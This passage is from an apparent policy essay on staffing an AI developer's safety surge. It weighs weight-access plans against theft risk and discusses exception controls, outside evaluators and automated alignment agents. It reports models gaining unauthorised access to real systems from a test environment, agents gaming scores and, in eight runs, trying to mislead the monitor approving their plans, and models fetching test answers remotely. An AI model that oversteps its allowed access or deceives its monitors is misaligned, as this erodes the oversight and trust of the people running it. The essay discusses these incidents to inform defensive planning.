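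The check would be fairly simple. An evaluator could count the accounts that can read the weight files and the people who can change the code that runs beside them, then compare a sample of actual access with the recorded approvals. The company could let the evaluator publish a range, such as "between 20 and 50 people", which would be of little use to an attacker. The evaluator could also measure how long the last ten safety hires waited for each kind of access, since a short access list is less reassuring if the people who test the model are still waiting for access.

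## Planning a surge: who gets which access, and when

A developer that knows how long its last safety hires waited for access can estimate in advance what a surge would achieve. Suppose it takes on 40 safety staff for a 26-week crisis. If each newcomer needs six weeks to ramp up and uses a quarter of an experienced colleague's time during those weeks, supervision takes 40 × 6 × 0.25 = 60 person-weeks. These numbers are invented, and a developer would need to substitute its own.

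### Four plans compared

| Plan | Access | Useful person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| A: vet first | None until full vetting ends after 20 weeks | 40 × 0 − 60 = −60 |
| B: interfaces first | Interface access for everyone after a two-week check | 40 × 18 − 60 = 660 |
| C: interfaces plus a prepared group | 10 pre-cleared people work in an enclave at once, and 30 get interface access after two weeks | 10 × 20 + 30 × 18 − 60 = 680 |
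| D: weights for everyone | Raw weight access for all 40 on the first day, without vetting | 40 × 20 − 60 = 740 |

Under plan A, the newcomers finish ramp-up just as the crisis ends, so the developer loses its supervisors' time and gains nothing. A manager who foresaw this would cancel the surge and avoid that loss.

Plan D produces the most work, but only 60 person-weeks (9%) more than plan C, and it gives 40 more unvetted insiders the ability to copy the weights. If each has a one in a thousand chance per year of becoming a route to theft, together they add about a 2% chance of losing the weights over the half-year. The extra work is worth that risk only if a theft would do less harm than losing 3,000 person-weeks of safety work (60 divided by 0.02), or about 58 years of one person's time. Losing the company's most capable model would surely do more harm than that, and the risk from each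 unvetted insider is probably higher than one in a thousand.

Plan B assumes that newcomers do nothing useful during the two-week check. If they practised on open-weight models during that time, and this replaced the first two weeks of ramp-up, B would also yield 740 and D's lead would disappear. The practice would probably replace less, because newcomers would still have to learn the company's own tools, but saving one week would bring B to 700.

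In a 52-week crisis, A yields 980 person-weeks and B 1,700, so full vetting eventually adds more time than it takes. B needs nine and a half weeks to make up for the supervisors' time, so it also fails in a shorter crisis. A developer that expects the crisis to end sooner than that should move existing staff instead of hiring.

The developer has to provide all the supervision at once, though the total looks small. For six weeks, 40 newcomers need the equivalent of ten experienced people full-time, just when the company can least spare them. If it took the newcomers in two groups of 20, six weeks apart, it would need only five supervisors at a time, but each person in the second group would lose six useful weeks, and B would drop from 660 to 540.

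### When interfaces can't serve all the work

The figures for B and C assume that interfaces can serve every urgent task. If they can serve only a share s of those tasks, and people on interfaces lose the rest of their time, B yields 720s − 60 person-weeks and C yields 140 + 540s.

| Share of urgent work that interfaces can serve | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −60 | 660 | 680 | 740 |
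| 80% | −60 | 516 | 572 | 740 |
| 50% | −60 | 300 | 410 | 740 |
| 0% | −60 | −60 | 140 | 740 |

C beats B in every row, so B is the best safe plan only for a developer that has no pre-cleared people. Clearing ten people in advance adds only 20 person-weeks if staff can do all the work through interfaces, but 110 if they can do half of it that way. The gain can be larger if a manager assigns all the work that needs the enclave to the ten people there. They supply 200 of C's 740 person-weeks before supervision, so C keeps its full 680 person-weeks after supervision until that work exceeds 27% of the total.

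In a 26-week crisis, B beats full vetting (A) at any share above zero. In a longer crisis, the people who waited for full vetting have time to catch up, so B beats A only if the share is above (T − 26)/(T − 8), where T is the length of the crisis in weeks. That threshold is 42% for a 39-week crisis, 59% for a year and 81% for two years.

A developer facing a long crisis can combine A and B by giving newcomers interface access after two weeks while full vetting continues. Suppose the crisis lasts a year and half the work can be done through interfaces. Suppose also that everyone moves to deeper access in week 20 and then needs another six weeks of ramp-up and supervision. The combined plan yields 1,160 person-weeks, compared with 980 for A and 820 for B. Combining the plans adds nothing in a 26-week crisis, because the second ramp-up would end when the crisis does.

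If the interfaces support only half the work, D's lead over C grows from 60 to 330 person-weeks, so a manager with poor tools will be much more tempted to hand out the weights. If engineers start building the tools only when the crisis begins and need 17 weeks, newcomers have three weeks of useful work and B yields 60 person-weeks instead of 660.

### What to prepare, starting with the slowest jobs

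The developer should begin with the interfaces and with fully vetting the people who will work in the enclave. Each takes four or five months in the example, and nobody knows when the crisis will come, so both have to start in ordinary times.

A company also needs to know whom it can call on. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends that government agencies inventory the AI security expertise they already have, and offers a list of skill types to help them find gaps. A company's inventory could be a spreadsheet that shows, for each safety task, who can do it, which checks they have passed and when those checks expire. ARI's *America's military is racing to integrate AI* proposes writing a reserve of cleared AI experts into law to make it more durable. A company can make its own reserve more durable by giving it a budget and a named owner who keeps the checks up to date.

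Newcomers need computing power as well as permission. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* found that outside evaluators often share a single connection to a new model with other testers, quickly hit its usage limit and can't finish thorough tests. The same could happen inside a company. If 40 newcomers share an allowance meant for ten and can do only a quarter of their work, plan B yields 120 person-weeks. The developer should therefore reserve both computing power and places in the enclave for safety staff.

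It can then run a drill in which five employees from other teams go through the whole process, from the identity check to a finished experiment, while someone times each step. This would replace the invented numbers with measured ones and probably reveal one or two missing permissions. Real newcomers will take longer because, unlike these employees, they don't already know the company.

### The first weeks

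| When | Who gets access | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Pre-cleared people enter the enclave, and vetted employees from other teams get interface access | One person takes charge, and security staff remove permissions to the weights that nobody uses |
| Weeks 1 and 2 | Newcomers practise on open-weight models | Vetting staff check identities and records, and managers assign supervisors |
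| Weeks 3 to 8 | Newcomers get interface access for named tasks | Supervisors train them, and some newcomers join the monitoring team |
| Week 9 onwards | A few people get deeper access if their task requires it and their vetting is complete | The person in charge reviews delays and exceptions weekly |
| End of the crisis | Surge permissions expire | Managers ask what newcomers could not do, and engineers improve the interfaces |

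Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar effort. From early April 2026, the company put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It reassigned roughly 150 engineers, some researchers temporarily moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

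Exit criteria are a good idea because they tie the end of a surge to finished work. Emergency access should still expire on a fixed date, or a team that never meets its criteria will keep that access indefinitely.

Anthropic's effort was thorough, but Anthropic says it missed evaluations, especially those in other organisations' systems. In July it reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems from a test environment where someone had left internet access open. It now asks outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default, verify the settings before every evaluation and tell the model exactly which targets are in scope. A monitor must be able to flag and end a run that leaves that scope. Newcomers' tests during a surge need the same rules, because people who are new to the tools and in a hurry are more likely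 to misconfigure a test environment.

### Exceptions that end

Some urgent work won't fit the plan. For example, a fault may appear only in the full-scale model, and the one person who understands it may have only interface access. The developer needs a quick way to grant exceptions, and should limit each exception to one person, one task, one model version and one kind of access for, say, 72 hours.

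The head of the safety work and the security officer on duty should both approve surge access. Neither should be responsible for release dates, and both need deputies for nights and holidays. If they disagree, a named executive decides. That executive should also approve every request for raw weight access, and only people who have already passed full vetting should be eligible for it.

An exception can shorten the wait for access, but it should never waive the identity check, the activity log or the requirement that a second person be present. It also can't replace a government export licence. RAND's SL5 forbids relaxing the rules even to repair a critical fault, so a developer at that level has to write its emergency procedure into the normal rules beforehand.

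Attackers benefit from emergencies because an approver under pressure may not question an urgent message that appears to come from a colleague. Approvers should therefore confirm each request in person or by calling a number they already have.

When the time runs out, software should withdraw the permission automatically. It should also close open sessions, delete temporary copies of the model and replace any passwords or keys the person used. Someone from the security team then compares the person's logged actions with the stated task. An extension needs a new request with a new reason, and a different approver should decide on it, since the original approver may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

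### Signs that the surge is failing

Anthropic's training checks show how people become the bottleneck. Its models learn partly in training environments, which are collections of tasks that reward success. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them for flaws that let a model cheat. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide on each flag. Anthropic froze changes to the environments for about a month, flagged over 10% of those in use, and returned the flagged ones to training only after someone had fixed them. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

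Newcomers would wrongly dismiss flags more often than experienced staff, at least at first. The developer could mistake the larger number of flags answered each day for progress, so it should have experienced staff recheck a random sample of dismissed flags.

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone requests the same exception for the third time | The normal rule doesn't fit the task | Change the rule or extend the interface |
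| Newcomers have no useful results after eight weeks | They lack context, computing power or supervision | Ask each what they are waiting for |
| Alerts wait longer every week | Too few people handle them | Move newcomers to monitoring before hiring more |
| Experienced staff have stopped their own work | Too many newcomers arrived at once | Delay the next group |
| People use each other's accounts | Official access is too slow | Close the shared accounts and fix the delay |

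Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), one of them wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account. Whoever is right, newcomers who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably say less, and their silence is hard to notice. The access rules should therefore name the people staff may talk to about a safety concern.

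### Tightening access first or hiring first

Some security staff would tighten access before anyone new arrives, because withholding a permission is easier than withdrawing it, and newcomers to a loosely controlled company may learn secrets before the controls are tightened. The safety team can reply that each week of delay loses 40 person-weeks of work in the example. An access overhaul that delayed everyone's start by four weeks would lose 160 person-weeks, nearly a quarter of what plan B yields.

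Much of the work of tightening access doesn't delay newcomers, because it removes permissions that existing staff no longer need. In spring 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, as part of the same effort in which it moved 150 engineers. This suggests a company can tighten access and reassign staff at the same time. But Anthropic was mostly moving people who already worked there, and it hasn't published how many accounts lost standing access or whether the reductions slowed any safety work.

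A good interface reduces the dispute over access to the weights. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* argues that services like Tinker could let companies reduce how many researchers, human or AI, need direct access to a model. A developer with such a service can cut direct access to the weights and add staff in the same month. A developer without one would stop some of its own safety research by cutting direct access, so it should probably keep that access until a replacement works, unless it has evidence of an attempted theft. Both can start hiring immediately, since new staff spend their first two weeks on open-weight models.

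### New employees or outside researchers

A company can also get help from researchers it doesn't employ. Cleo Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* (July 2026) argues that outside safety researchers should have access to the same models as a developer's employees, mainly to use as research assistants. If AI speeds up research, people with the best model will get much more done than people with an older one. Nardo expects public models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and thinks equal access might be worth more than a tenfold increase in staff at outside organisations.

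Nardo lists five causes of the gap, starting with the one expected to matter most:

1. The developer never releases its best model.
2. It releases the model months after employees start using it.
3. Safeguards block outsiders' work but not employees'.
4. The model costs too much, or usage limits are too low.
5. Outsiders can't fine-tune the model for their own tasks.

Estimates of the gap depend on forecasts. Nardo uses figures from the AI Futures model, in which the best internal AI speeds up software research 84-fold by February 2029, while one three months older speeds it up ninefold. Nardo warns that these figures probably exaggerate the gap, since outsiders will concentrate on work where AI helps less. The figures also come from one model of a future in which progress keeps accelerating. If progress is slower, a three-month lag matters much less, and the claim about a tenfold increase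 in staff no longer holds.

Nardo expected safeguards to be a small problem, but some commenters on the post had already run into them. One reported that cyber safeguards had become a huge issue for research on controlling AI systems. Another, at the research group Forethought, was blocked fairly often while doing strategy work. These are only a few reports, but they concern publicly available models, so releasing a model doesn't by itself give outsiders equal access.

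The main objection to giving outsiders access is security, because each one is another route for an attacker and a fine-tuning service can leak company secrets. *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers* argues that a moderate number of researchers can get limited access without the company losing control of its weights. For example, they could send interpretability code to the company to run, much as NDIF's users do. A reader of Nardo's post adds that the risk need not rise much if there is, say, one outsider with access for every five employees who have it. This is plausible for interface access, though a service that is safe for trusted employees may need more protection before outsiders use it.

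The same reader points out that safety employees may also lose access if a company restricts its best model to a shrinking group. Better protected services would then help employees as well as outsiders. This point is the most useful part of the argument for a surge planner, because one well-built interface can serve newcomers, existing staff and outsiders.

Experienced outsiders may also become useful sooner than new employees. Suppose ten outside evaluators need a two-week check, but only two weeks to ramp up because they have tested similar models before. After subtracting supervision time, they would contribute 215 person-weeks in a 26-week crisis, compared with 165 from ten new employees under plan B. But if the company takes another five weeks to agree on terms, the evaluators would contribute no more than the new employees. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level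 access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Such disputes are much easier to settle before a crisis.

There are also too few evaluators to replace a surge of employees. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Better tests are expensive. One evaluation company would need to buy unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, to build a harder cyber test responsibly. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short testing periods and limited access to evaluators' need to stay on good terms with the companies, which give access voluntarily.

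Putting evaluators inside the company gives them more access but doesn't increase how many there are. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. That may be too pessimistic if they choose a narrow question, but he is right that full access doesn't give evaluators time to read everything.

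Outsiders offer independence. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company, while many of its employees do. Outsiders also need to start early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A developer should therefore hire employees for most of the work and sign contracts in advance with a few outside teams, so they can check the company's conclusions while there is still time to change them.

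### People or AI agents

An AI agent doesn't need weeks to learn a codebase, and a company can start a hundred agents in an afternoon. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) tested whether agents can do one kind of safety work, retraining a model to fix a known fault. The study covered ten faults, such as deception, flattery and giving in to malicious prompts.

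For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier results, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and blocked it if it broke the rules, for example by using test questions as training data. The agent then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their scores and code before trying again.

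The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults and also worked on a test they had never seen. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their proposals covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favored the agents because they could improve their methods after each score, while the humans could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which overstates their performance because some of the scores were lucky. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. But Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues treat the result as support for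 dividing the work, with agents searching for promising methods and people refining them.

The price makes this division attractive. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore cost at most $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day.

A further test came closer to what a developer would need in a surge. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent tried to fix an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the agent had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. To keep the runs cheap, Chen and colleagues let the agent write only training examples, not new training methods, so a fine-tuning service would have given it all the access it needed.

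Agents still need access rules. Chen and colleagues checked all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39. In most of these, the agent re-ran an unchanged method to get a better score by luck, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. Anthropic also says it found that Claude can take test answers from a remote service. Agents should therefore get only the files for their task and no internet access. Removing internet access did no detectable harm in the August study, though Chen and colleagues tried this only once.

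Copies of one model are also less independent than 40 people. If one copy would steal a file in a certain situation, the others probably would too, so a second copy's approval is a weak substitute for a second person's. A person or a different model should check any action that affects the real weights.

Human supervision takes time as well. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 1,601 short papers would take 400 hours, or ten person-weeks. That is a sixth of the 60 person-weeks for 40 newcomers, but 15 minutes may not be enough to notice a subtle mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could fail even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. Much of the work has no clear test of success, so agents and people could overlook the same errors and wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

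This objection applies only weakly to the August study, which chose faults that existing tests could measure. It matters a lot in a surge, because the crisis may well involve a fault that nobody has seen before. Agents can't search for a fix until people work out what went wrong and build a test that gives the agents a score to improve.

A developer with good agents will probably need fewer newcomers for routine retraining, but it should hire more experienced ones. It also shouldn't start the agents and train 40 newcomers in the same week, because the ten experienced people supervising the newcomers would probably also have to check the agents' results.
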